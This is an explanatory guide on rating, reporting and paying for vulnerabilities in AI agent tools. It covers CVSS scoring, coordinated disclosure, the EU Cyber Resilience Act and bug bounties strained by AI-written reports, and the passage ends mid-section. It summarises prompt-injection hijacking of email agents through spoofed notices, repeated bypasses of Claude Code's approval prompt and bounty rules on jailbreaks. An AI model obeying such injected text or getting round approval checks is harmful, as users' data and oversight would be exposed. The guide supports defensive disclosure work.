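A researcher and a vendor who agree that a flaw is real may still disagree about its severity. OX Security's advisory includes Bisheng, a platform for building AI applications. Anyone could register for a Bisheng account, and a logged-in user could add an MCP server with any command, which Bisheng would run.

Version 3.1 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System turns each rating into a number. When the damage stays within the component that has the flaw, the formula is:

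impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

score = impact + exploitability, rounded up to one decimal place, with a maximum of 10

C, I and A are the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability. An attacker who can run any command may be able to read data, change it and stop the service, so all three are high, which has the value 0.56. The other ratings are:

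- AV, the attack's route: over a network (0.85)
- AC, its complexity: low (0.77)
- PR, the privileges required: an ordinary account (0.62)
- UI, whether a victim must do something: no (0.85)

This gives:

impact = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.87

exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 2.84

The sum is 8.71, which rounds up to 8.8, a high severity. Changing one assumption at a time produces these scores:

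| Assumption | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account, serious harm of all three kinds | 8.8 | |
| Open registration counts as needing no account (PR = 0.85) | 9.8 | +1.0 |
| Only administrators can add servers (PR = 0.27) | 7.2 | −1.6 |
| A victim has to take some action (UI = 0.62) | 8.0 | −0.8 |
| A sandbox prevents any leak and limits the other harm to low (C = 0, I = A = 0.22) | 5.4 | −3.4 |

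The assumption about damage affects the severity score most. If the command runs in a sandbox with no secrets or data from other users, the flaw drops from high to medium severity. Open registration raises the score by only one point, but that is enough to change the rating from high to critical. OX Security calls the flaw critical in its advisory, which is consistent with treating an account anyone can create as no real barrier.

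A base score should reflect a reasonable worst case across installations. A sandbox can therefore lower the score if it is part of the product, but should not if only careful users add it. Those users can calculate a lower score for their own systems if the advisory gives the individual ratings as well as the total.

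## Reporting a flaw to the maintainers

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the maintainers get time to fix it, and then one or both of them publish the details. Two international standards describe the vendor's part. ISO/IEC 29147 covers communication with outsiders, from receiving a report to publishing an advisory, and ISO/IEC 30111 covers how the vendor investigates and fixes the flaw internally. The *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, from the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, is more useful to a first-time researcher because it also covers the researcher's part and what to do when the process breaks down.

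Suppose an auditor has confirmed that the hypothetical note-reading server opens files outside its workspace.

### Finding a private channel

The auditor first looks for the project's security policy. Open-source projects often keep it in a file called SECURITY.md, and many companies list a contact in a security.txt file on their website. A good policy also states which versions still get fixes and which kinds of report the maintainers won't accept. LlamaIndex, for example, doesn't accept reports of prompt injection.

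On GitHub, maintainers can switch on private vulnerability reporting, which adds a form to the project's security page. Only the maintainers and the reporter can see the submitted report. If the form isn't available, reporters usually write to a security email address instead.

The details of a flaw don't belong in a public bug report, because everyone who follows the project may get a copy by email, and deleting the report doesn't recall those copies. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other people's software, avoids public trackers by default. If a project lists no private contact, the auditor can open a public issue asking for one without describing the flaw.

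### What a usable report contains

A maintainer who has never met the auditor should be able to reproduce the flaw from the report alone. For the note-reading server, a report might contain the following:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Summary | A caller can read files outside the workspace |
| Versions | Confirmed in 1.4.1; the same code is in 1.2.0 and later |
| Broken rule | The tool's description limits it to the workspace |
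| Attacker | Anyone who can choose the file name; not tested through a model |
| Steps | Start the server in a clean container, plant a marker file, make one call, then run the control |
| Evidence | The tool's reply and a log of the files it opened |
| Harm | Exposes any file that the server's account can read |
| Severity | The individual CVSS ratings as well as the total |
| Suggested fix | Find the file's true location and check that it is inside the workspace |
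| Origin | A scanner alert, confirmed by hand |
| Next steps | A proposed publication date and the name to credit |

OpenAI's reports typically include a summary of the harm, the affected versions and, where possible, steps to reproduce the flaw or a proof of concept. When feasible, OpenAI also supplies a container so that the maintainers don't have to rebuild the test setup.

Under Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, reports also carry a label if AI found the flaw. They include any possible fix that Anthropic's tools have produced, labelled with its source. A suggested fix can save maintainers work, but they still have to review it as they would any other code from a stranger.

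The "Attacker" row is easy to leave out. Without it, a maintainer may think the auditor is claiming that a web page can steal files through the agent, fail to reproduce that attack, and close a valid report about the tool.

### Agreeing on the flaw and testing a fix

The first reply often confirms only that the report has arrived. OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports about its own products within three business days, and asks reporters to keep the details private while it works on a fix. The maintainers then try to reproduce the flaw and decide whether it breaks a security boundary, which versions it affects and how severe it is.

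GitHub lets maintainers write the fix in a temporary private copy of the project and invite the reporter to help. According to GitHub's documentation, automated tests don't run on these copies, so someone has to run them another way. For the note-reading server, the maintainers would rerun the proof of concept and its control. They would also check related tools, such as one that deletes notes, for the same fault, and confirm that the fix works in older versions they still support.

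The reporter is well placed to attack the fix before release, which may catch an incomplete patch like the one for telnetd.

### The identifier, the advisory and the credit

Each CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) assigns CVE identifiers for a defined range of products. Under the CVE Program's rules, the CNA whose range fits the product best gets the first chance to assign an identifier. Many large software companies are CNAs for their own products. GitHub can assign identifiers for open-source projects it hosts, and the maintainers request one through their draft advisory. If no other CNA covers the product, the reporter can ask a CNA of last resort, such as MITRE.

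A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) can reserve an identifier before the flaw is public. The maintainers can then cite it in the fix, the release notes and the advisory, so that users can match them more easily.

The advisory should come out with the fixed version or soon after. In an open-source project, anyone can read the change that repairs the flaw, so a fix without an advisory may alert attackers while leaving users unaware that they need to update. The advisory needs to state the affected and fixed versions, the possible harm, the severity, and what users should do, including any temporary protection for those who can't update yet.

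The advisory usually credits the finder, unless they prefer to stay anonymous. GitHub has separate labels for people who found the flaw, reported it or wrote the fix. OpenAI asks for credit under the name of its security research team and its AI system Aardvark, and may also name individuals.

Two people may find the same flaw independently, so it helps to have proof of who knew what and when. Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding, which is a string of characters computed from the finding's details. When it later releases the details, anyone can recompute the hash to check that they haven't changed. This proves only that Anthropic had those details by the time the hash became public. The date listed beside a hash on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than that (Anthropic, 2026).

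### When nobody answers

If the maintainers don't reply, the message may have gone to a spam folder or an abandoned address. The reporter can try a second channel, contact a recent contributor, or publicly ask for a private contact. A dated record of every attempt is helpful because any later decision to publish will depend on whether the maintainers had a fair chance to respond.

The next step is to contact a coordinator, an organisation that passes reports between finders and vendors. The CERT Coordination Center does this, as do many national computer security incident response teams (CSIRTs). A coordinator may have better contacts, and a vendor may take its message more seriously than one from a stranger. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first tries to contact the vendor, whether or not a fix exists.

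Under Anthropic's new policy, which takes effect in January 2027, the company aims to bring in an outside coordinator if the maintainers haven't replied after 15 days. It still publishes when the normal deadline runs out. OpenAI doesn't specify a number of days, but it reserves the right to inform a coordinator or the public if the maintainers are unreachable or unresponsive.

If the project is abandoned, the maintainers may never fix the flaw. The auditor can still publish an advisory recommending that users disable the tool or switch to a maintained alternative, so silence from the maintainers isn't a good reason to drop the finding.

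### When the flaw is in a shared dependency

Many agent frameworks use the same libraries for opening files, fetching web pages and connecting to MCP servers. If the note-reading server relies on a library to reject bad file names, the auditor can call the library directly with the same input. If the library accepts a name that it is documented to reject, the auditor should report the flaw to the library's maintainers. If the library isn't documented to check file names, the server's developers have to add the check.

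A flaw in a shared library normally gets one CVE identifier, however many products include the library. Those products still need to update, and automatic updates won't reach any that copied the code instead of installing the library as a dependency. The auditor should agree with the library's maintainers on which products to warn before publication.

Companies that find a flaw in an open-source component sometimes fix only their own copy. From 11 December 2027, the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of the products it covers to report such flaws to whoever maintains the component, and to share the code or documentation for any fix they have developed.

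### When several frameworks are affected

When developers make the same mistake independently, each product needs its own report and CVE identifier. If the fault lies in a shared protocol, the CVE Program's rules still give each faulty product its own identifier, provided developers could have followed the specification safely. A single identifier can cover the specification itself if it leaves no safe option. The dispute over commands launched through MCP was partly about this distinction.

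Timing is harder with several vendors, because the first advisory can reveal the flaw in everyone else's product. The parties usually agree on a shared publication date, but a leak is more likely in a large group. If each of 30 vendors had a 2% chance of revealing the flaw early, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak would be about 45% (1 − 0.98³⁰). It therefore makes sense to tell each vendor only what it needs for its own fix, and to have another date ready in case the flaw gets out.

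When a flaw affects many projects at once, Anthropic aims to give every maintainer the necessary information and support before publication. That may be impossible for very common flaws. The OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, points out that some types of flaw are too widespread to report to each maintainer by hand, and suggests distributing the fixes automatically. This could work for flaws with a standard fix, but would work less well for missing permission checks, where the right fix depends on who is supposed to have access.

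### Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies compared

Both companies use AI to find flaws in other people's software, and each has published rules for reporting them. Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027.

| | Anthropic's new policy | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Software covered | Open source, plus closed source that Anthropic has permission to test | Open source and commercial, including products OpenAI uses |
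| Human review | A researcher has generally confirmed the finding | A security engineer reviews every report |
| Normal deadline | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 days for others | None |
| Extension | 14 days on request, if the maintainers are making progress | Not applicable |
| Flaw under attack | 7 days, with a possible 7 more | May publish without consent |
| Dispute over severity | Usually accepts the maintainers' view | May publish |

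Anthropic's previous deadline of 90 days applies until the end of 2026. A critical flaw that Anthropic reports on 1 January 2027 will therefore have an earlier deadline (31 January) than one it reports the day before (31 March).

Under both the old and new policies, Anthropic may publish before the deadline if a fix comes out sooner. Garrity, in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, argued that this contradicted the old policy's rule that Anthropic would generally wait 45 days after a fix before publishing full technical details. Both rules can hold if Anthropic first publishes a basic warning and adds the technical details later. The new policy keeps both rules but shortens the wait to 30 days, and it still doesn't specify how much the first publication will contain.

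OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) explains that the company sets no deadline because it expects its models to find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly. OpenAI usually publishes only with the maintainers' explicit consent, but it allows broad exceptions, including when maintainers haven't acted with "appropriate diligence", when publication protects OpenAI or its users, and when the two sides disagree materially over severity or the fix.

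Which policy is more lenient therefore depends on the team. A small team that needs four months to fix a flaw is better off under OpenAI's policy, as long as it keeps OpenAI's trust. A team that disagrees about severity has more protection under Anthropic's policy, which also gives it a date to plan around, though volunteers with only a few hours a week may struggle to meet that date.

Anthropic says in its policy that a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports. But of the 5,087 findings it had reported to maintainers by 2 November 2026, 3,225 (63%) had not gone through the independent check that outside security firms performed on the rest. Some maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. According to the dashboard, these 3,225 findings may include false positives. It doesn't show how many of them someone at Anthropic had reviewed.

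Anthropic also promises to agree on a sustainable pace before sending a project many findings. For a small project, this may matter as much as the deadline.

### Who replied in the email-agent study

In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested agents that read and send email and found that an attacker could take control by sending a message that looked like a technical notice about the mailbox. The attack eventually worked on all 63 applications tested. They reported it to the makers of those applications and of four agent frameworks.

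| | Contacted | Acknowledged the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frameworks | 4 | 4 (100%) |
| Applications | 63 | 18 (29%) |
| Total | 67 | 22 (33%) |

Four frameworks are too few to show that framework maintainers nearly always respond, but the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the 22 vendors that acknowledged a report had been a random selection from the 67, they would have included all four frameworks only about 1% of the time. Framework maintainers may be more used to security reports, while a small application may have nobody assigned to read them. Some application makers may also have thought that someone else should solve prompt injection.

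An acknowledgement also doesn't mean that the flaw has been fixed. The reports led to 16 CVE identifiers, but the flaws behind them were still unfixed when the researchers published the latest version of their paper in 2026. They withheld the identifiers and the vendors' names so that attackers couldn't use them to find vulnerable products.

### What Anthropic's dashboard shows

Anthropic's dashboard gives a much larger set of results, but it covers open-source software in general. Many of its CVE records concern memory errors in programs written in older languages, and such errors are rare in agent tools. Coopersmith (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, soon after the dashboard's launch, that it uses "disclosed" to mean reported to the maintainers.

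| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Findings reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched as a share of reported | 6% | 12% |

By November, maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the findings (71%). This rate can't be compared with the 33% in the email study, because Anthropic counts any response, while Wu and colleagues counted only vendors that formally acknowledged the risk.

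The 12% figure understates the share of reported flaws that maintainers will fix, because many of the reports were recent and a patch takes time. Suppose a company sends 1,000 reports at the start of each month, and maintainers fix every flaw exactly three months later. At the end of the sixth month, the dashboard would show 3,000 of 6,000 flaws fixed, or 50%, even though maintainers will fix them all.

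Delay doesn't explain everything, though. Even if all 629 patches were for findings reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those 1,596 findings. So most of the early findings probably had no known patch more than five months later. Some of them may not have needed one, for several reasons:

- Some unchecked findings may be false alarms.
- A real bug may be outside what the maintainers consider a security problem, so they may decide not to fix it.
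- Several findings may describe the same bug. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October and November because the company removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings.

The patch count could also be too low, since Anthropic may not notice every fix. It excludes bugs that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Garrity found several cases in the public record where a patch appeared to predate the report.

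A better measure would be the share of all valid findings reported in a given month that had a fix after 90 days and after 180 days. Even that wouldn't show how many users were safe, because a patch protects only those who install it.

Flaws also take time to reach maintainers. Outside firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but only 1,862 of the findings they checked had gone to maintainers. Some of the others were duplicates of known bugs. Anthropic attributes much of the backlog to a lack of capacity and says human review is the step that limits the pace.

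About three weeks after the dashboard's launch, Garrity noted that ten findings were past the 90-day deadline and still unpublished. Anthropic may have granted extensions, but outsiders couldn't tell. VulnCheck, which published Garrity's criticism, sells vulnerability data and so has an interest in fuller publication.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Coordinated disclosure is mostly voluntary, but the Cyber Resilience Act adds some legal duties for software on the EU market. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027.

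The EU Cyber Resilience Act defines an actively exploited vulnerability as one for which there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. Mondaq's *Incident Reporting Under The EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that penetration testing and ethical hacking don't count as active exploitation. An auditor's proof of concept therefore doesn't trigger the manufacturer's duty to report, but sending the manufacturer logs of a real attack may well trigger it.

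The manufacturer then has three deadlines, which the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page summarises:

1. Within 24 hours of learning of the exploitation, it sends an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours of learning of it, it sends a fuller notification about the product, the flaw and any available protection.
3. Within 14 days of a fix or other protective measure becoming available, it sends a final report.

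These go to a national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, through ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. The manufacturer must also tell affected users. Severe security incidents, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into a product, have the same first two deadlines, and the final report is due a month after the second notification.

The 24-hour deadline is for a confidential warning to the authorities, so the manufacturer doesn't have to publish or repair the flaw by then. If the flaw is already going through coordinated disclosure, the CSIRT may delay passing the report to its counterparts in other countries.

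#### Who has to report

For agent frameworks, the answer depends largely on whether someone makes money from the software.

| Who | Duty to report active exploitation |
|---|---|
| A company that sells an agent or framework for users to install | Since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market |
| A company that builds a free framework into a product it sells | The same, for its own product |
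| An organisation that supports a free framework intended for commercial use (a "steward") | From 11 December 2027, to the extent that it helps develop the software |
| A person who publishes a framework without making money from it | None |
| A contributor who doesn't control the project | None |
| An outside security researcher | None |

Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) describes non-binding guidance that the Commission adopted in July. If a company offers both a free and a paid edition of open-source software, it is the manufacturer of the paid one and only a steward of the free one. Free software can still count as commercial if the publisher uses it to make money from other products or services. Offering optional paid support does not by itself make the software commercial. Software that users can reach only as an online service is usually outside the Act.

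*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) also gives December 2027 as the start of the stewards' duty. The European Commission confirms that stewards won't face fines under the Act. Manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although small companies are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The article on fines isn't among the parts with an early start date, so these penalties appear to apply only from December 2027.

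Under the Act, researchers will be able to report vulnerabilities voluntarily to a CSIRT or ENISA, but according to Markovic, the platform will accept these reports only in a later phase. For now, researchers have to use the existing channels.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also have a coordinated disclosure policy, provide a contact address for reports, and publish information about vulnerabilities they have fixed. This should make it easier to find the right contact at a company that sells an agent. A volunteer who makes no money from a framework will still have no duty under the Act to answer a report.

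## Reward programmes and the flood of reports

A reward programme, or bug bounty, pays outsiders for valid vulnerability reports about an organisation's software. Companies such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run the forms, accounts and payments for many of these programmes. Language models have made reports much easier to write, and since January 2026 several programmes have cut their payments or stopped accepting reports.

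### How a programme handles a report

Suppose the company behind the hypothetical note-reading server runs a programme. A report would usually go through these steps:

1. Scope. The auditor checks that the programme covers this product and this type of flaw.
2. Submission. The auditor fills in a private form. Anthropic's terms, dated May 2026, require a working proof of concept and usually one vulnerability per report.
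3. Triage. Reviewers try to reproduce the effect and decide whether it crosses a security boundary. At curl, an open-source program for transferring data over the internet, this takes from hours to several days and usually involves several people, as its lead developer Daniel Stenberg explains in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).
4. Duplicate check. Anthropic pays only for the first report that it can reproduce, and pays once if several flaws have the same cause.
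5. Severity. The reviewers rate the flaw, often after discussing it with the reporter.
6. Payment. Many programmes pay according to severity.
7. Publication. Anthropic asks researchers to keep the details private until it confirms in writing that they can publish.

The duplicate check matters more now that many people run similar tools on the same code. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* reports that open-source maintainers can hear about the same flaw several days in a row. A researcher who submits a flaw one day after someone else may earn nothing, even if the work is sound.

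### Which programmes cover agent frameworks

Until mid-2026, an auditor who found a flaw in an open-source agent framework could often report it to Huntr, a programme for open-source AI software. Huntr's *Participation Guidelines* offered money to both the finder and the maintainer who fixed the flaw. Huntr stopped accepting these reports on 30 June 2026, partly to spare maintainers the work of triage. Reports still unprocessed on 31 July stay private, and no reward is paid for them.

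Huntr now runs competitions in which researchers attack AI agents in environments it controls. It still accepts reports of flaws in model file formats, and its *New top bounty* lists a maximum payment of $3,000 for them. For flaws in independent frameworks, Huntr recommends GitHub's private reporting, which does not itself pay researchers.

The large AI companies pay mainly for reports of flaws in their own products. The table draws on terms from Anthropic, OpenAI (2026), Microsoft and GitHub, and on press reports about Google.

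| Company | What it accepts | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code, including Claude Code | Harmful or false model output; denial of service; edits made in a mode where the user has accepted all edits in advance |
| OpenAI | Security flaws, and hostile text that reliably hijacks another person's agent | General jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its content rules |
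| Microsoft | Flaws in its AI products, and some open-source code | Prompt injection that affects only the attacker; types of flaw for which it is already investigating a broad remedy |
| Google | Flaws in its AI products; supply-chain flaws in its open-source projects | Most product flaws in its open-source projects, since 1 October 2026 |
| GitHub | Flaws in its own services with a demonstrated impact | Prompt injection through content that the user chose to give an AI tool |

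Because of these exclusions, programmes can treat similar findings differently. If a user asks an agent to read a hostile document and the agent leaks the user's files, OpenAI may pay for the report. GitHub would generally hold the user responsible for the same leak, because the user decided to trust the document.

OpenAI requires such an attack to work at least 50% of the time. The attack in the earlier example, which succeeded in 4 of 20 trials, would not qualify. The threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes some attacks that would probably succeed if the attacker could repeat them.

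DIGIT reports a maximum reward of $100,000 in OpenAI's security programme, and Kowatek's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward* describes Google's programme for AI products. Microsoft has expanded its programme to cover code it did not write. According to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, Microsoft paid over $20 million to 562 researchers in a year, compared with $17 million to 344 researchers previously. The average payment per researcher fell from roughly $49,000 to $36,000.

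### What happened at curl

Curl isn't an agent framework, but Stenberg has published more detail about the reports it received than most maintainers do about theirs. Its reward programme ran from 2019 and paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities.

| Period | Volume of reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Fairly stable | Over 15% |
| 2025 | More than double earlier years | Under 5% |
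| March and April 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg blames the fall on a mass of worthless AI-written reports ("slop"), weaker work by humans, and reporters more interested in finding fault than in helping. Some reports described functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. Curl stopped paying rewards at the end of January 2026 to remove the incentive to send such reports. It also left HackerOne, but returned on 1 March, still without rewards.

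By April the slop had gone. Stenberg told Elektroniktidningen that the main reason was better tools rather than the end of payment, since many other projects had seen the same improvement. Ending payment did not keep the volume down either. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) records that reports to curl soon reached about twice the 2025 rate, almost all of them written with some help from AI.

The volume of good reports became a separate problem for curl, which has asked researchers to file flaws of low or medium severity in public from 26 October. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg attributes the change entirely to the number of reports. He says the main maintainers are overloaded and hopes more people will help assess them.

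### Cuts and closures elsewhere

In March 2026 HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a fund that had paid curl's rewards. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that 80% of the fund's payouts had gone to people who found flaws and 20% to work on fixing them. HackerOne said that AI had sped up discovery, which upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them.

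GitHub kept its programme but split it in two. GitHub (2026) set these rates for reports made from 27 July:

| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme | Findings needed to qualify for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

The Hacker News calculates in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that GitHub cut public rewards by at least half at every level. A newcomer who qualifies for the VIP tier with two high-severity findings earns $10,000 for work that would earn an established researcher $40,000.

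Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme on 1 October, citing automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid". Markovic (2026) reports in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* that some flaws may still qualify under Google's cloud programme, and that Google promised an update in the first quarter of 2027.

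Google's experience seems to contradict curl's, where slop was still rare in September. This may be because Google was still paying rewards, or because the two count reports differently. Stenberg separates ordinary bugs from false reports, while Google refers only to reports that are "not valid", which could include real bugs that don't affect security.

### The cost of review

Let h be the hours needed to review one report and v the share of reports that are valid. The review time for each valid report is then:

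hours per valid report = h / v

If each report takes one hour to check and 5% are valid, finding one valid report takes 1 / 0.05 = 20 hours, 19 of them spent on invalid reports. At 15%, it takes 6.7 hours. The CyberSec Guru's *What Happened to HackerOne?* cites HackerOne's own figure of roughly a quarter valid for March 2026, which would mean about four hours, so curl in 2025 was an unusually bad case.

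One hour per report is probably too low for curl. Xakep's *Bug bounty программа Curl закрывается из-за ИИ-слопа* (2026) reports that each submission needed three or four reviewers and took between 30 minutes and three hours. If that range applies to each reviewer, one report took 1.5 to 12 hours of work. If 5% of reports were valid, that amounts to 30 to 240 hours for each real vulnerability.

The formula can also mislead, because a lower cost per valid report doesn't always mean less work. Compare two hypothetical years based on curl's rates, with one hour of review per report:

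| | Poor reports | Better reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 100 | 200 |
| Valid share | 5% | 15% |
| Valid reports | 5 | 30 |
| Hours of review | 100 | 200 |
| Hours per valid report | 20 | 6.7 |

The team spends a third as much review time on each valid report, but its total review time doubles and it has six times as many flaws to fix. Review time may grow even more, because Stenberg has found that better reports take longer to assess.

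Someone who sends on raw scan results pays far less than whoever has to review them. In his slides *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At 30 minutes each, reviewing them would take 1,780 hours and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan.

### Proposed remedies

#### A required proof of concept

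Anthropic and GitHub both require reports to include a working demonstration. GitHub welcomes AI-assisted research as long as the researcher has checked the result. Requiring a demonstration should stop reports of invented crashes, since a reviewer can run it and see that nothing happens.

Requiring a proof of concept does much less to filter out real bugs that aren't vulnerabilities. In November 2026, curl received reports of 45 suspected vulnerabilities from an Anthropic scanning service that it had asked to join. Every finding came with a way to reproduce it. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Stenberg reports that the maintainers confirmed five as vulnerabilities (11%) and judged 36 to be ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and for the remaining finding, the suggested change would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. Curl had recently raised its standard for low-severity flaws, which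 explains part of the low rate. Even so, people still had to decide whether each demonstrated effect crossed a security boundary.

Briefly's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* quotes a statement that Google would also require stricter proof for some project tiers. Reports would need either a reproduction in Google's own fuzzing system or a fix that the project had already accepted. The pause followed some months later.

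An honest newcomer must spend time building a test setup, perhaps a day or two for an unfamiliar framework. The rule is hardest on people who find flaws that need a paid account or unusual timing to trigger.

#### Submission fees

Charging a fee for each report would make mass submission expensive. If each of a sender's reports has a 5% chance of being valid, it earns $12.50 on average at GitHub's public rate for a low-severity flaw, so a $20 fee would make the sender lose money on average. For medium-severity flaws the average is $100, and the same fee would deter hardly anyone.

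Stenberg decided against charging a fee for curl vulnerability reports because international payments and refunds create work, and because some people with real findings would not pay. Curl offers no reward, so a reporter could only lose money. A fee would also take a larger share of income from a student in a poor country than from a company running thousands of scans.

#### Reputation limits

GitHub now limits people who lack a good record on HackerOne. A newcomer gets up to four submissions to establish one. If each has an independent 15% chance of being valid, the probability of at least one success is:

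1 − 0.85⁴ ≈ 48%

About half of such newcomers would use up their submissions without a valid report. If each report had a 30% chance of being valid, about a quarter still would, and one valid report may not be enough to reach the threshold. This burden falls almost entirely on newcomers, though they can reduce it by sending only their strongest findings.

People can also evade the limits fairly easily if they can open new accounts. Curl found HackerOne's reputation system and settings insufficient. According to LWN, Stenberg also tried banning people, but they could return the next day under another name; he also asked reporters to declare their use of AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports.

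#### Automated triage

HackerOne recommends AI filters with human oversight. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 reports, 50 of them valid, and passes on 90% of the valid reports and 20% of the invalid ones. Reviewers would then read 45 valid reports and 190 invalid ones. At one hour per report, their work would fall from 1,000 hours to 235, but they would miss five vulnerabilities.

That is a good trade-off for an overloaded team if the filter performs this well. Reviewers can check this by reading a random sample of rejected reports. Stenberg considers AI good at finding bugs but still weak at understanding their security context, which a filter has to judge. A newcomer whose valid report is among the five may never reach a human, whereas an established researcher often knows someone to ask. A simple appeal process would help, though people who send bad reports would use it too.

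#### Lower rewards, or payment for fixes

Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, argues in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* that rewards should fall because AI has made bugs easier to find. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered Microsoft's bug bounties, points out that almost any payment is enough to attract cheap AI labour. Curl's experience supports her doubt that small cuts would help, since reports kept rising even when it paid nothing. Lower rewards may instead drive away skilled people who live on bounties.

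Another option is to pay people for fixing flaws rather than finding them. Google is directing researchers to its Patch Rewards Program, which pays for security improvements to its open-source projects. Proposed fixes are easier to filter than written reports, because automatic tests can reject many of them before a person reviews them. Curl runs about 200 such checks on each proposed change.

Paying only for fixes would save little time if the hard part is deciding whether the flaw is real. At curl, the repair is usually quick once the team has confirmed a vulnerability. Many of the Anthropic service's findings included suggested patches, and a few of those patches were almost exactly right, but more often the maintainers had to write the fix themselves. Paying only for fixes would also shut out newcomers who can demonstrate a flaw but don't know the project well enough to repair it.

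Of these remedies, requiring a proof of concept has the best balance of benefit and harm. Newcomers have to do work that a sound audit needs anyway, and the effort doesn't depend on who they are. Programmes that still receive too many reports could add a filter and check the reports it rejects. Fees and strict reputation limits are harder to justify, because they exclude honest beginners and may barely slow a determined sender.

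### The objection to paying bug by bug

Elad Meged, a founding engineer at the security company Novee, points out that even valid reports can leave a design weakness in place when each flaw is fixed separately. He reported several flaws in the default setup of Claude Code's automated workflow for code repositories. Anthropic paid for the reports and fixed each flaw, but Meged kept finding new ways to exploit the same weakness in the design.

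In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Meged argues that paying for each bypass lets a company treat every finding as isolated, close the report and consider the matter settled while the underlying fault remains. He also says paying was "the right call", Anthropic treated him well, and its fixes were neither inadequate nor lazy.

The objection is about what a company does after it pays. Without payment, Meged might have stopped after the first report, and nobody would have seen the pattern. A programme can keep paying for individual findings while someone reviews related reports together to check whether they share a cause.

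Anthropic's terms go some way towards this. They describe a broader fix for ways to bypass Claude Code's command approval prompt. Until it is finished, Anthropic still welcomes reports of such flaws but will probably close them as duplicates if the fix will cover them. Microsoft similarly excludes types of flaw that it is already investigating broadly.

These rules keep companies from paying repeatedly for one design fault, but they give researchers less reason to look for further examples, which could show whether the broader repair works. They can also be unfair to newcomers, who cannot know that an internal project already covers a finding. Anthropic reduces that risk by announcing its project in the terms. A company could also offer a separate reward for showing that several flaws share a cause, or for getting around the broader repair.

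## When to publish and how much to say

Bug bounty programmes usually ask finders to keep vulnerabilities secret until the company agrees to publication, and maintainers who pay nothing tend to ask the same. This agreed period of secrecy, called an embargo, is meant to get a fix to users before attackers know there is a vulnerability to look for.

Preparing the fix can take months. According to *How to report a security issue in an open source project*, a single flaw in the web framework Django can require patches for up to four versions, plus an advisory, a CVE identifier and coordination with the Linux distributions that package the software. Secrecy slows the work further. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, points out that maintainers can't use their public code repository, automated tests or usual outside reviewers, and must keep track of who knows about which flaw.

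People who share news under embargo often use the Traffic Light Protocol to label who may see it. Red means named recipients only, amber means an organisation and those of its clients who need to know, green means a trusted community, and clear means anyone. The labels have no legal force, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) notes.

An embargo can fail if attackers learn of the flaw before users have the fix, or if the fix reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the new code with the old.

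### When attackers know first

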